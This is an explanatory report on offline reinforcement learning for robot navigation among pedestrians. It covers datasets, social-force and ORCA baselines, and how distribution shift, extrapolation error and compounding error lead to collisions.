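# Offline reinforcement learning for robot navigation among pedestrians: distribution shift, conservatism and safety

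## Robots among pedestrians and learning from recorded data

Offline reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a controller from a fixed set of recordings of what a machine sensed, what it did and how well that went. From these recordings, an algorithm works out a way of acting that should do better than the recorded behaviour, without trying anything out itself. For navigation among pedestrians, the machine is a wheeled robot in a place such as a hospital or a shopping centre, and the recordings are hours of that robot driving among people while an older program or a human operator steers. This avoids exposing pedestrians to a robot that is still learning, but it does not guarantee that the finished robot is safe.

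Robots have navigated among pedestrians since the late 1990s, when RHINO guided visitors around the Deutsches Museum in Bonn and MINERVA did the same at the Smithsonian. The robot has to reach a given spot without touching people, crowding them or getting in their way. The survey *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots* (Kabir and Mysorewala, 2025) also lists legibility (people can tell what the robot is about to do) and politeness, including rules such as not driving between two people in conversation. These demands conflict. A robot that stays parked against a wall touches nobody but never reaches its destination, and one parked in a doorway also gets in people's way.

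### The task as a decision problem

Suppose a robot is crossing a hall to a door four metres ahead. Two people are walking towards it, and the gap between them is slightly wider than the robot. It can go through the gap, or pull aside and let them pass before carrying on.

Reinforcement learning treats this as a chain of small decisions, one every quarter of a second in the set-up of Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Crowd Navigation in Dynamic Environment with Offline Reinforcement Learning*. The *state* is what the robot has to go on at each decision. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, wrote it as one short list of numbers for the robot and one for each person $i$:

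$$s = (d_g,\ v_{pref},\ \mathbf{v},\ r), \qquad w_i = (\mathbf{p}_i,\ \mathbf{v}_i,\ r_i,\ d_i,\ r + r_i)$$

A bold letter stands for two numbers, one along each axis of the floor. The robot's list contains its distance to the goal, preferred speed, current velocity and radius. The person's list contains their position, velocity, radius, distance from the robot, and the sum of the two radii, which is the distance between centres at which the robot and person touch. The robot is at the origin and the x-axis points at the goal, so the same encounter in a different hall produces the same numbers. Zhou and colleagues used nearly the same lists. Neither version includes where the two walkers are heading or whether they have noticed the robot.

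An *action* is a velocity for the next instant. Chen and colleagues gave the robot 80 to choose from, five speeds in each of 16 directions. The *reward* is a number that scores each step. Chen and colleagues set it to 1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision, a small penalty for coming within 20 centimetres of somebody, and 0 otherwise. A *policy* is the rule that maps the state to an action. The *discount factor*, here 0.9, shrinks rewards that arrive later. Chen and colleagues scaled the discounting by the robot's preferred speed, so at a preferred speed of one metre per second, each second of delay reduces the value of arriving by a tenth.

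The *Q-value* of an action is the expected total discounted reward if the robot takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. Suppose the robot reaches the door in four seconds by going through the gap and in seven by waiting. The discounted reward for arriving is then 0.9⁴, about 0.66, if it goes through and 0.9⁷, about 0.48, if it waits. Suppose also that one time in ten a walker drifts into the gap and the robot hits them after a second. The Q-value of going through is then 0.9 × 0.66 − 0.1 × 0.225, or roughly 0.57, which is still higher than the value of waiting. It stays higher until the chance of a collision reaches about one in five, though including the penalty for passing close would lower that threshold somewhat. Below the threshold, going through the gap is the correct choice under this reward, not the result of a learning error.

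A robot does not get these probabilities handed to it, so it has to estimate Q-values from experience. Most methods do this with the Bellman equation, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on the subject, give for the best possible policy as

$$Q^{*}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\!\left[\max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s$ is the present state, $a$ the action, $r$ the reward, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $s'$ the next state. The value of a move is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best move from the next state, averaged over the possible next states. After the robot moves into the gap, for example, the walkers may have parted or closed up, and each outcome is weighted by its probability. The algorithm starts from arbitrary guesses, then repeatedly computes the right-hand side and shifts the left-hand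 side towards it. With a complete table of states and actions, the guesses converge on the true values. With a neural network in place of the table, convergence is no longer guaranteed, though Levine and colleagues reported that large networks tended to converge in practice. The maximum on the right-hand side is taken over every possible move, including unrecorded moves, which an algorithm that learns only from recordings can badly overrate.

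### Social forces, ORCA and the robot that freezes

Robots drove among people long before anyone trained them to do it with offline reinforcement learning. The older methods still matter because they supply much of the recorded data and most of the simulated pedestrians.

In 1995 Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, described walkers as if forces were pushing them about. One term pulls a pedestrian towards the velocity they would like to have:

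$$\vec{F}^{0} = \frac{1}{\tau}\left(v^{0}\vec{e} - \vec{v}\right)$$

where $v^0$ is the desired speed, $\vec{e}$ the desired direction, $\vec{v}$ the actual velocity and $\tau$ the time the walker takes to recover after a disturbance, half a second in their simulations. Other terms push the pedestrian away from people and walls, and the push fades exponentially with distance. Add the terms up and the result says how the walker will speed up, slow down or turn. The forces stand for motives and not for physical contact. Helbing and Molnár were thinking of town planning, not robots, and their simulated crowds sorted themselves into lanes and took turns at a narrow door, much as real ones do. Roboticists later steered robots by the same sums. Kabir and Mysorewala judge the approach too crude for the more tangled interactions of a dense crowd.

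Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA) chooses a robot's velocity geometrically. For each person nearby, the robot rules out velocities that would cause a collision within a short time. It makes only half of the correction needed to avoid the collision, assuming the person will make the other half. It then chooses the remaining velocity closest to its preferred velocity.

Chen and colleagues showed how much ORCA depends on pedestrians reacting to the robot. They ran 500 simulated crossings in which the pedestrians reacted to the robot and 500 in which it was invisible to them. ORCA collided in none of the first set and in 57% of the second. The simulated pedestrians were also running ORCA, so, as Chen and colleagues note, the zero holds by design. ORCA was also slower in the first set, taking 12.3 seconds per crossing against 10.6 for their learned policy. Real people presumably fall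 somewhere between the two settings, since most step aside but some are distracted, for example by a phone.

Another approach forecasts each person's path and then searches for a route that avoids all of them. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described how this leads to the *freezing robot problem*. Once the surroundings pass a certain level of complexity, the planner rates every forward path as unsafe, and the robot stops or swerves unnecessarily. In the scene with two walkers, the forecast for each of them is a patch of floor that widens the further ahead the robot looks. Two seconds out, the patches overlap and leave no gap, although the walkers would have made room.

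In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) argued persuasively that better forecasting would not solve the problem. Even if the robot knows exactly where two people walking shoulder to shoulder will go if nothing disturbs them, it still has no way through. A human gets through because everybody adjusts a little, and a forecast that treats each walker separately omits this adjustment, however accurate it is. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) adopts the same conclusion, that the robot needs a model of people and robot avoiding each other jointly.

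Trautman tested this in a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime, over 488 runs, in crowds of up to nearly one person per square metre. A planner with no model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as his best cooperative planner. A purely reactive planner was not good enough above 0.55 people per square metre. He was testing his own method in a single cafeteria and used overhead cameras to track the diners, so the exact ratio may not carry over to a robot that relies on its own sensors. Freezing also carried risks. In one run the robot hit a wall while trying to avoid people, and *Frozone* (2020) points out that a robot that halts or dithers in a crowd can collide as a result.

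### Trial and error near people

A learned policy might pick up this give-and-take without anyone having to model it explicitly. The standard way to learn such a policy is *online* reinforcement learning, in which the robot acts, collects the results, updates its policy and acts again.

A robot that learns by reinforcement has to act badly for part of its training, because it can only find out what a move is worth by making it. Chen and colleagues trained their policy first on 3,000 demonstrations by ORCA and then on 10,000 episodes of its own. Over the first 5,000 of those episodes, the share of random moves fell from half to one in ten, where it stayed. At about ten seconds a crossing, 10,000 episodes take only about 28 hours of driving, but nobody would approve a robot that chooses one move in ten at random while travelling at walking speed in a busy corridor. In *Ratatouille*, Han, Vanniasinghe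 and colleagues (2025) say that reinforcement learning among real pedestrians is unsafe, since the policy is bound to collide with things while it learns, and that it needs a lot of data. Zhou and colleagues add that much of the data is wasted, because the early experience is poor and robots usually discard old experience as the policy changes.

So researchers train in simulation, where no one can get hurt. Chen and colleagues ran their 10,000 episodes in about ten hours on a desktop processor. The weak point is the simulated people, who all followed ORCA, with some random variation in its settings, and were all crossing a circle four metres in radius. A policy trained among them learns how ORCA gives way, which may differ from how a tired visitor with a suitcase does. That difference is harder to correct by improving the simulator than, say, an error in wheel friction.

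Kabir and Mysorewala list the move from simulation to real hardware as one of the field's persistent difficulties. Their tables support this: of 25 methods that learn values in the way described above, 17 ran only in simulation. Chen and colleagues ran their policy on a Segway robot, but published only a video of it and no numerical results. Levine and colleagues called training in simulation pragmatic and often effective, but they also took its popularity as a sign that offline methods were not yet good enough, since good ones would often remove the need to build a detailed simulator by hand.

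### Learning from recordings

In *offline* reinforcement learning, the algorithm trains only on a fixed set of recorded data, and the robot runs the resulting policy only after training ends. Older papers call this batch reinforcement learning. "Off-policy" is a broader term that also covers methods that reuse old data while collecting more. Each entry in the data holds a state, the action taken there, the reward, and the next state. For the hall, these are the positions of the two walkers, the robot's commanded velocity, the score for that quarter of a second, and everyone's positions at the end of it. The *logging policy* is the controller or person that drove the robot during recording.

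*Behaviour cloning* is the simpler way to use the same recordings. It ignores the rewards and trains a network to predict the recorded action from the state, so if the operator always waited for pedestrians, the network learns to wait too. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) note in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* that it seldom does better than the operator, which is a problem when the operator was not an expert. Offline reinforcement learning uses the rewards to tell good actions from bad ones. In principle, it can combine a sensible approach from one recording with a smooth exit from another to produce a crossing that appears in neither.

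Learning from recorded data prevents harm during training but gives a much weaker guarantee against harm in use. The learning itself puts no one at risk, and although someone had to drive a robot among people to make the recordings, they could use a controller they already trusted. Bozkurt and colleagues still warned in 2026 that a policy trained offline can perform arbitrarily badly in the real environment, because its behaviour drifts away from what the recordings cover.

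Han and colleagues provide an example that uses behaviour cloning rather than reinforcement learning. They recorded more than 11 hours of driving on a dense university campus and trained entirely offline. Changing the network and the training procedure, while using the same data, cut collisions per metre to a sixth of the rate with plain behaviour cloning, even though both policies were equally safe to train.

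Much of the effort to make offline policies safer in use goes into conservatism, a word that has two meanings in the literature. Bozkurt and colleagues write of conservative Q-values, meaning estimates that a method keeps deliberately low for actions the data do not support. Chen and colleagues call a robot conservative when it slows right down to avoid a crowd. This report calls the first *value pessimism* and the second *cautious motion*, and neither guarantees the other. If the operator in the recordings always drove through gaps and never waited, waiting is the unfamiliar action, so a pessimistic method assigns it a low value and the robot drives through the gap. If the operator had always waited, the same method would have produced a robot that waits. If the recordings cover both choices thoroughly, pessimism has little effect, and a robot trained with the reward from the earlier calculation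 will accept nearly a one-in-five chance of hitting somebody to save three seconds.

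## What the recorded data contain and leave out

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues found few general datasets for training a crowd-navigation policy offline, so they made their own in a simulator.

### Half a million steps in a simulator

Six simulated pedestrians cross a circle four metres in radius, and each sets off for a new random spot as soon as it reaches its goal. A harder version has nine, some of whom cross a ten-metre square instead. All of them steer by ORCA, and so does the robot. At each step the program takes the velocity that ORCA picks for the robot and adds random noise:

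$$a_t = \mathrm{ORCA}(s_t) + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\ 0.1)$$

It then moves the robot and stores the step as one entry, called a *transition*, with a flag showing whether the crossing has ended. A crossing ends when the robot arrives, hits somebody or runs out of time, and the next one starts immediately. Recording stops at 500,000 transitions, or about 35 hours of driving at four transitions a second.

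The noise adds some actions to the data that ORCA would not have chosen, but they are fairly close to the ones it would have. The noise typically shifts the robot by two or three centimetres per step if 0.1 is the standard deviation in metres per second, or by about eight centimetres if it is the variance.

Zhou and colleagues also made the robot invisible to the pedestrians. Because ORCA relies on the other party to do half of the avoiding, an invisible robot keeps hitting people. To limit this, they gave the robot a safety space, an extra margin of 0.2 metres around everyone. It still collided in 7.3% of the crossings in the simpler dataset and 8.3% in the harder one.

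That margin greatly affects how often ORCA collides. Su, Fu and colleagues (2025) cut it to 0.02 metres in *Integrating Offline Pre-Training with Online Fine-Tuning*, a follow-up from the same group, so that their own method would have something to improve on. ORCA then collided in 38.8% of 500 test crossings among five pedestrians, compared with 6.6% of Zhou and colleagues' tests, which used the wider margin and six pedestrians.

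A third dataset from the group falls between these two. In *SPLC*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained on what they call "medium" level data, in which nearly a quarter of the crossings ended in a collision. They do not say which controller drove the robot or whether the pedestrians reacted to it.

| Dataset (500,000 transitions each) | Pedestrians | Reached the goal | Collided | Average time when successful |
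|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, simple | 6 | 92.7% | 7.3% | 14.0 s |
| Zhou and colleagues, complex | 9 | 91.6% | 8.3% | 16.2 s |
| Chen, Fu and colleagues | 6 | 76.2% | 23.6% | 11.7 s |

Researchers therefore largely determine the collision rate in a simulated dataset. A policy that collides in 6% of its tests is only slightly better than the robot in the first row, but its collision rate is a quarter of the rate in the last row.

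### Recordings of real people

For the *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)*, Karnan, Nair and colleagues (2022) drove two robots, a wheeled Clearpath Jackal and a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot, around the University of Texas campus in Austin. Four operators steered by joystick while walking about two metres behind. They drove when the paths were busy, and near the football stadium on two match days. The dataset covers 138 runs, 40 kilometres and 8.7 hours of driving, a quarter of the driving time in one of Zhou and colleagues' simulated datasets. The recordings contain laser scans (lidar), camera images, inertial readings, the robot's own estimate of its movement (odometry) and the joystick commands.

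Using SCAND for offline reinforcement learning requires adding pedestrian positions and rewards. The dataset doesn't label where the pedestrians are, so a detector has to find them in the scans and images, and its mistakes end up in the state. It has no rewards because Karnan and colleagues meant it for imitation. They trained a behaviour-cloning policy on it and had 14 people meet the robot one at a time. On a five-point scale, the participants rated the policy 4.4 for how considerate it was and 4.7 for how safe they felt, compared with 2.9 on both for a standard planner, so the operators' driving was worth copying.

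Still, all the driving took place in one city, and Karnan and colleagues warn that the data may reflect local habits such as keeping to the right. An operator also always walked behind the robot, and some pedestrians may have been making way for that person.

*Toward Human-Like Social Robot Navigation* (2023) notes that driving robots around for hours is expensive. For its dataset, MuSoHu, people walked through public places with the sensors instead. *SACSoN* (Hirose, Shah and colleagues, 2023) lists MuSoHu at 20 hours and 100 kilometres, and its own dataset at 75 hours, recorded by a robot that drove itself around offices.

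If no robot was present, researchers have to infer robot actions from how a person walked. They calculate the forward speed and turning rate that would carry a robot from the walker's position and heading at one moment to those at the next. They also have to guess the goal, usually by picking a place that the walker reached later. Ordinary video lacks lidar, depth and odometry, so even the distance to the nearest pedestrian is an estimate. Processing cannot recover how those pedestrians would have reacted to a robot instead of a person.

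### Near-collisions and untried actions

In Zhou and colleagues' simpler dataset, 7.3% of crossings end in a collision, but only about one transition in 770 records one. A successful crossing takes 14 seconds, or 56 transitions, so the whole set holds roughly 9,000 crossings and 650 collisions. Each collision ends its crossing and so fills only one transition. The collisions are also all of the same kind, in which a robot steered by a slightly noisy version of ORCA runs into somebody who ignored it. Real-world recordings probably contain far fewer collisions, because an operator showing a robot how to behave does not steer it into people or test how close to them it can stop.

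The data also contain few alternatives to the recorded action. To choose between driving through the gap in the hall and waiting, an algorithm needs data on how both turn out from similar states. ORCA returns one velocity for each state, so if it drives through the gap once, it will do so again whenever the pedestrians are in the same positions. A nudge of a few centimetres does not make it wait instead. The recordings therefore contain hundreds of slightly different drives through the gap and hardly any examples of waiting.

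Data from several human operators are more varied. Karnan and colleagues used 16 runs by two operators along one campus road to train and test a network that identified the operator from ten seconds of data. It was right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that there is more than one considerate way to drive through a scene. That is surely true, but the test is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because the network's inputs included the joystick values and it may have learned how each operator handles a joystick. Only four of the runs were available for testing it.

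### Intentions the operator could read

An operator also notices things that the dataset does not record. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2022) note in *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph* that the robot cannot observe pedestrians' goals and preferred ways of walking. The operator can often guess them from a pedestrian's glance or slowing pace.

A *hidden confounder* influences both the action and the outcome but is missing from the data. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, an Oxford thesis (Shao, 2025), gives the example of airline tickets. Prices and sales both rise in the holiday season, so an algorithm trained without information about holidays may learn that raising prices sells more tickets.

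Suppose that half of all pairs of walkers in the hall are about to make room. The operator can tell which, drives through when they are, and waits when they are not. Driving through then ends in a collision 1% of the time. Suppose also that driving through the other pairs would end in a collision half the time. A robot that cannot tell the pairs apart and always goes through will hit somebody in about 25% of cases. With the rewards and times used earlier, going through is worth about 0.43 to this robot, less than the 0.48 for waiting, but the value estimated from the recordings is 0.65.

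Recording the same operator for ten times as many hours would give the same wrong answer. Value pessimism would not help either, because the data contain many examples of going through. Shao therefore treats confounding as a separate problem from distribution shift, which has received most of the attention in offline reinforcement learning.

Simulated datasets like Zhou and colleagues' do not have this problem, because ORCA picks its velocity from positions, velocities and sizes, all of which are in the stored state, and the noise is random. A method can therefore do well on such data and still fail on recordings of a human operator. SCAND's camera images may show the glance, but reducing them to a list of positions and velocities removes it.

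One of Shao's remedies relies on an *instrumental variable*, which affects the outcome only by changing the action. Fuel cost can serve as one for ticket prices. Random noise on the joystick command would qualify in principle, because it moves the robot for reasons unrelated to anyone's intentions. But small nudges would reveal little about going versus waiting, and large ones would be unsafe near people. Shao tested the methods on ticket pricing and standard simulated benchmarks, not on crowds.

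### Reactions nobody recorded

Each transition records only the next state that followed the robot's action. If the robot waited and the pedestrians kept walking toward it, the data don't show whether they would have made way had it moved forward. People do change course for robots. *Evaluating Robot Influence on Pedestrian Behavior Models for Crowd Simulation and Benchmarking* (Agrawal, Dengler and Bennewitz, 2024) simulates each scene twice, with and without a force that the robot exerts on the pedestrians, to measure how far their paths move. Real scenes can't be rerun this way. The force is itself a model of how people react, so the accuracy of the measurement depends on that model.

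An invisible robot removes the reaction altogether. Write $w$ for the pedestrians' present state, $w'$ for their next one, $s$ for the robot's state and $a$ for its action. Among real people, the probability of $w'$ depends on all of these. If the robot is invisible, then

$$P(w' \mid w, s, a) = P(w' \mid w)$$

The robot's action still determines where the robot ends up, but it has no effect on anyone else. In Zhou and colleagues' million transitions, no pedestrian steps aside for the robot, hesitates in front of it or crowds it. No algorithm could learn from these data that edging slowly into a gap may widen it. Trautman found that a robot needs this kind of cooperation from pedestrians in a dense crowd.

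Liu and colleagues use the invisible setting because a robot among pedestrians who always give way can learn to force everybody aside and collect a high reward for it. Chen and colleagues (2018) wanted a clean test of whether the robot could anticipate people, and conceded that the visible setting is more realistic. The invisible setting encourages cautious motion because a robot that never gains from people yielding has no reason to count on it. This caution comes from the simulated people, not from value pessimism. The robot is likely to wait or go around where a person would gladly have made room.

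If pedestrians never react to the robot, one recording of them is enough to work out the result of any robot movement. A program keeps the recorded people on their original paths, moves the robot along a new one, and checks for collisions. *HiCrowd* (2026) tests planners this way and also with pedestrians who react according to ORCA. It justifies the test without reactions by arguing that people nearby may overlook a small robot or respond too late.

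### Pedestrians replayed from internet videos

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues trained a policy on such replays in *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (September 2026). They cut 44 online videos of walking tours, filmed in 29 cities, into 20-second clips. Software estimated the depth of the scene, the camera's path, the walkable ground and the position and velocity of every visible pedestrian. After dropping clips with nobody nearby or a failed reconstruction, they had 6,075 clips (33.8 hours) for training and 2,155 from other cities for testing. On average, only 2.5 people are in view.

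The policy learns by trial and error inside the clips, so strictly speaking this is online reinforcement learning, but it takes place in a simulator built from recordings and puts nobody at risk. The robot can move freely while the video plays. It starts within two metres of the person who was filming and heads for a goal near a point that person later reached, at least 15 metres further on. It receives a reward for progress and for reaching the goal, and a penalty for collisions.

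The reconstruction is inexact. When Wang and colleagues ran the camera holder's own path through the collision check, 28% of the test clips failed (21% of all test clips because of a pedestrian). Tourists with cameras do not collide with pedestrians that often, so either the estimated positions are off or the simulated robot is too bulky for gaps that people slip through.

The fully trained policy reached its goal in 92.6% of the test clips and hit a pedestrian in 3.7%. The comparisons between variants used shorter training, which gave 91.4% and 4.4%. Behaviour cloning, which copied the movements of the person filming, reached the goal in only 55.3%. Increasing the training video from a quarter of the full set to half raised the policy's success rate from 81.8% to 88.2% and cut pedestrian collisions from 13.5% to 5.0%. Using the full set reduced collisions only slightly further, to 4.4%.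 Adding a penalty for coming within 1.2 metres of anybody, which was meant to encourage caution, raised pedestrian collisions to 11.5% and increased the time the robot spent close to people.

Wang and colleagues also trained policies in the same scenes with two kinds of pedestrian that do react. One kind followed the social force model, with a pull towards the recorded path. The other followed Trajectron++, a neural network they had trained on the same videos to predict people's movements. The table gives the success rates. Arena is an independent simulator with up to 14 social-force pedestrians.

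| Tested on | Trained on replay | Trained on social force | Trained on Trajectron++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed pedestrians | 91.4% | 75.6% | 90.0% |
| Social-force pedestrians | 93.4% | 88.7% | 93.3% |
| Trajectron++ pedestrians | 91.9% | 75.5% | 91.3% |
| Arena, 160 scenarios | 81.2% | 58.1% | 70.0% |
| Real robot, 20 trials | 19 of 20 | not tested | 15 of 20 |

In the video scenes, the results for replay and Trajectron++ are too close to show which is better. Replay did better in Arena, where it also slightly outperformed HEIGHT, the best of three existing planners, at 75.0%. Each variant apparently had only one training run, so some of the gap in Arena may be due to chance.

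Surprisingly, pedestrians who ignore the robot are as good to train on as pedestrians who respond to it. This is probably partly because a robot that can avoid people who hold their course can also avoid people who give way, while a robot that can avoid people who give way can't necessarily avoid those who don't. The replay-trained policy hit pedestrians in 4.4% of clips when they ignored it and in only 1.8% when they followed the social force model. The policy trained among social-force pedestrians did worse than the other two, even when tested among social-force pedestrians. It also spent three times as long within 1.2 metres of people as the replay-trained policy did, which suggests that it had learned to depend on people moving out of its way.

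The replayed pedestrians had reacted to the person filming, and the robot starts near that person and goes the same way. Their recorded reactions are therefore about right as long as the robot behaves roughly as that person did. The clips are also fairly uncrowded, so the robot seldom needs anyone's cooperation to get through.

The comparison was between recorded movement and two models of human reaction, not real human reactions. Wang and colleagues suggest that Trajectron++ smooths away rare behaviour and that its errors build up as a simulation runs. If so, the comparison shows that recorded movement is better training material than these models, but a better model of how people react to robots might still outperform replay.

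The real-robot trials used a four-legged Unitree Go2, which had to reach a goal eight to ten metres away in each of five scripted encounters. The robot ran every encounter twice indoors and twice outdoors with each method. A trial failed if the robot hit an obstacle or came within 0.3 metres of a pedestrian. A conventional planner that treated people as stationary obstacles passed 8 of the 20 trials, and the replay-trained policy passed 19. Its one failure came indoors, where the robot's speed limit of half a metre per second left it too little time to move out of a pedestrian's way.

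This is good evidence that a policy trained only on video can run on a real robot and anticipate an approaching person. It is much weaker evidence about whether to train with replayed or reactive pedestrians. A gap as wide as 19 successes against 15 would occur by chance nearly one time in five, and 19 out of 20 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about a quarter. All the methods also ran with a separate collision monitor, which may have prevented some contacts. The larger problem is that people walked set paths past the robot, much like pedestrians in a replayed video, so the trials favour a policy trained on replay. They do not show how it would perform in a packed corridor, where the robot gets through only if people adjust to it.

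## How distribution shift leads to collisions

Recordings cover only part of what a robot will meet later. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the states, actions and pedestrian behaviour in the training data and those that occur when the robot is in use. Most machine learning assumes that the two match. Offline reinforcement learning can't assume this, because a policy that drove exactly like the logging policy would not improve on it. Levine and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that the algorithm has to estimate what would have happened if the robot had driven differently from the recordings.

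For a robot among pedestrians, distribution shift takes three forms. The policy may choose actions or reach states that are not in the data, or the people around the robot may behave differently from those in the data. Each form leads to collisions in a different way, and a method that addresses one may do little about the others.

### Unseen actions

The trouble with unseen actions starts at the maximum in the Bellman equation, which also covers moves that nobody made in the recordings.

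Suppose the robot has 81 velocities to choose from (the 80 that Chen and colleagues used, plus standing still), and the recordings contain five of them in states like the present one. Suppose also that all 81 are in truth equally good, and that the algorithm has the five recorded values exactly right. For the other 76 the neural network has to extrapolate. Say its errors $\varepsilon_i$ are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1. These estimates are right on average, but the maximum picks out the highest one, and the largest of 76 such errors averages

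$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{1 \le i \le 76} \varepsilon_i\right] \approx 2.4 \times 0.1 = 0.24$$

The algorithm therefore values the next state about 0.24 too high, which is nearly the size of the usual collision penalty of 0.25. In the hall, going through the gap was worth more than waiting if the chance of a collision was below about one in five. If the operator always waited, the data contain no examples of going through. If the algorithm overestimates the value of going through by 0.24, the robot will do so at any chance of collision up to nearly one in two.

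This illustration is rough. A network tends to make similar errors for similar velocities, and if the 76 errors amount to only ten independent ones, the largest averages 0.15. Real moves also differ in value. Driving straight into a walker is worth about 0.7 less than waiting, so an error of 0.24 would not make the robot do it. But an error of that size can change the choice between moves of nearly equal value, and a dense crowd presumably produces many such choices.

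In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) called this *extrapolation error* and traced it to three causes. The first is missing data, as with the operator who never drove through. The second is having too few examples of an action to show how often it goes wrong. If one pass in ten ends in a collision, there is still about a one in three chance that ten recorded passes include no collisions, which would make the gap look safe. The third is that training gives every transition the same weight, so the network fits common situations, such as crossing open floor, better than rare ones that the new policy may run into more often.

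An online learner makes the same errors but can correct them by trying the overrated move, seeing the result and lowering its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues note that some overestimation can even help online, because it leads the robot to try actions it knows little about. An offline learner cannot test the moves it overrates, so its estimates stay too high.

"Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration" demonstrated the effect of distribution shift on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In the most telling experiment, two copies of the same algorithm trained simultaneously on the same data. One copy chose the actions during collection, and the other only learned from the results. The copy that only learned did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the other copy's stayed stable. In another experiment, the offline copy trained on a million steps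 from an expert but soon switched to actions the expert had not taken, because it overestimated their value.

More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) trained a standard online algorithm on expert recordings of a simulated running robot. The policy's actual rewards were negative, but its Q-values were huge and positive, and a larger dataset didn't fix this. In an article for the website AIhub, Aviral Kumar and Avi Singh (2021) reported such estimates of around ten billion in some cases.

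The diagnosis still holds, although these results are old and come from algorithms built for online use. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (Durkin, Stolte and colleagues, 2025), a study of chemical reactor control, states that the usual online remedies reduce the overestimation only slightly. One such remedy is double Q-learning, which uses two value estimates to limit the bias from taking a maximum. Zhou and colleagues chose implicit Q-learning for their crowd robot because it never evaluates unseen actions.

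### How the error reaches earlier states

An overestimate also spreads. The value of each state feeds into the value of the one before it, so a mistake about the moment between the two walkers alters the decision to head for them in the first place. Kumar and colleagues write the total error $\zeta_k$ after $k$ rounds of training as

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\right]$$

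where $\delta_k$ is the new error from the current round and the last term is the discounted error from the next state. The discount of 0.9 per second comes to about 0.974 per quarter-second step. An overestimate of 0.24 at the gap still adds about 0.16 to the value four seconds earlier.

New errors add to this one as it passes back to earlier states. A four-second crossing has 16 decisions, and all but the last lead to another state whose value the algorithm has to estimate. Suppose the maximum adds 0.24 at each of those 15 states, on top of the error carried back from later states. The estimated value at the start is then about 2.9 too high, although no crossing can be worth more than 1.

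Errors in the estimated values of moves do harm when they are uneven, because the robot chooses a move by comparing those values. If every value were too high by the same amount, the robot would drive exactly as before. Kumar and colleagues showed the problem on a small grid where the recorded policy went to one corner and the goal lay in another. Standard training spread large errors from rarely visited squares to well-covered ones, so even the values of recorded actions became unreliable.

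A recorded collision is one of the few things that stop estimation errors from spreading. It ends the crossing, so the algorithm learns the penalty of −0.25 directly, without having to estimate the value of a next state. But collisions are rare even in Zhou and colleagues' simulated data, and the algorithm has no recorded outcome for most ways of getting too close to a pedestrian, so it has to extrapolate.

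### Unfamiliar states

A policy that sticks to recorded actions can still reach a state the operator never encountered. Suppose it drives slightly faster than the operator did and reaches the two walkers half a second early, before they have made room. The data contain no example of how to get out of this situation, but the network still produces a velocity. If that velocity is a poor one, the robot ends up in a state even less like the recorded ones, a process called *compounding error*.

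The best-known result about it concerns behaviour cloning. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state it as

$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^{*}) + T^{2}\varepsilon$$

Here $J$ is the total cost of a run, $\pi^{*}$ is the expert, $\hat{\pi}$ is the copy and $T$ is the number of steps. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is how often the copy picks a different action from the expert, measured only in states that the expert visits. Nothing limits the copy's error rate in other states, so the bound allows for the worst case, in which the copy gets every step wrong once it has left the expert's path. It can leave at any of the $T$ steps, and leaving can add up to $T$ to the total cost, which is why the bound contains $T^2$.

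On a 14-second crossing of 56 steps, a robot with an error rate of 1% per step would make about half a mistake on average if it could always return to the expert's path at once. If it never returns, it gets about 13 of the 56 steps wrong on average. Doubling the length of the crossing raises that to 45, more than three times as many. The bound for the shorter crossing is 31. Ross and colleagues note that in some problems the cost does grow with the square of the length.

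The quadratic bound applies to the number of wrong steps, not to collisions, since a crossing ends at the first collision. The chance that the robot leaves the expert's path during a crossing is at most $T\varepsilon$, or 56% in this example, and this limit grows only linearly with the crossing's length. It is still high for a policy that matches the expert 99% of the time.

Later theory is more favourable to cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied networks trained with the *logarithmic loss*, which penalises a network more heavily the less probability it gave to the recorded action. For these networks, with a fixed number of demonstrations, the shortfall relative to the expert grows only in proportion to the length of the run, even when every step carries its own reward. When the total reward has a fixed ceiling, as in Chen and colleagues'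 scheme, the shortfall need not grow with length at all. In Foster, Block and Misra's experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, longer runs did not make the copy worse relative to the expert.

These results hold only if the expert always chooses the same action in the same state, the copy uses one rule for all time steps, and the network can represent the expert's policy exactly. The growth can be quadratic again if the copy learns a separate rule for each step, or if the expert's choices vary at random and mistakes are hard to recover from.

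ORCA nearly meets the conditions, apart from the noise that Zhou and colleagues added to its actions. Human operators meet them less closely, because they react to glances that the data don't record and each drives differently. The favourable result therefore applies better to simulated recordings than to real ones.

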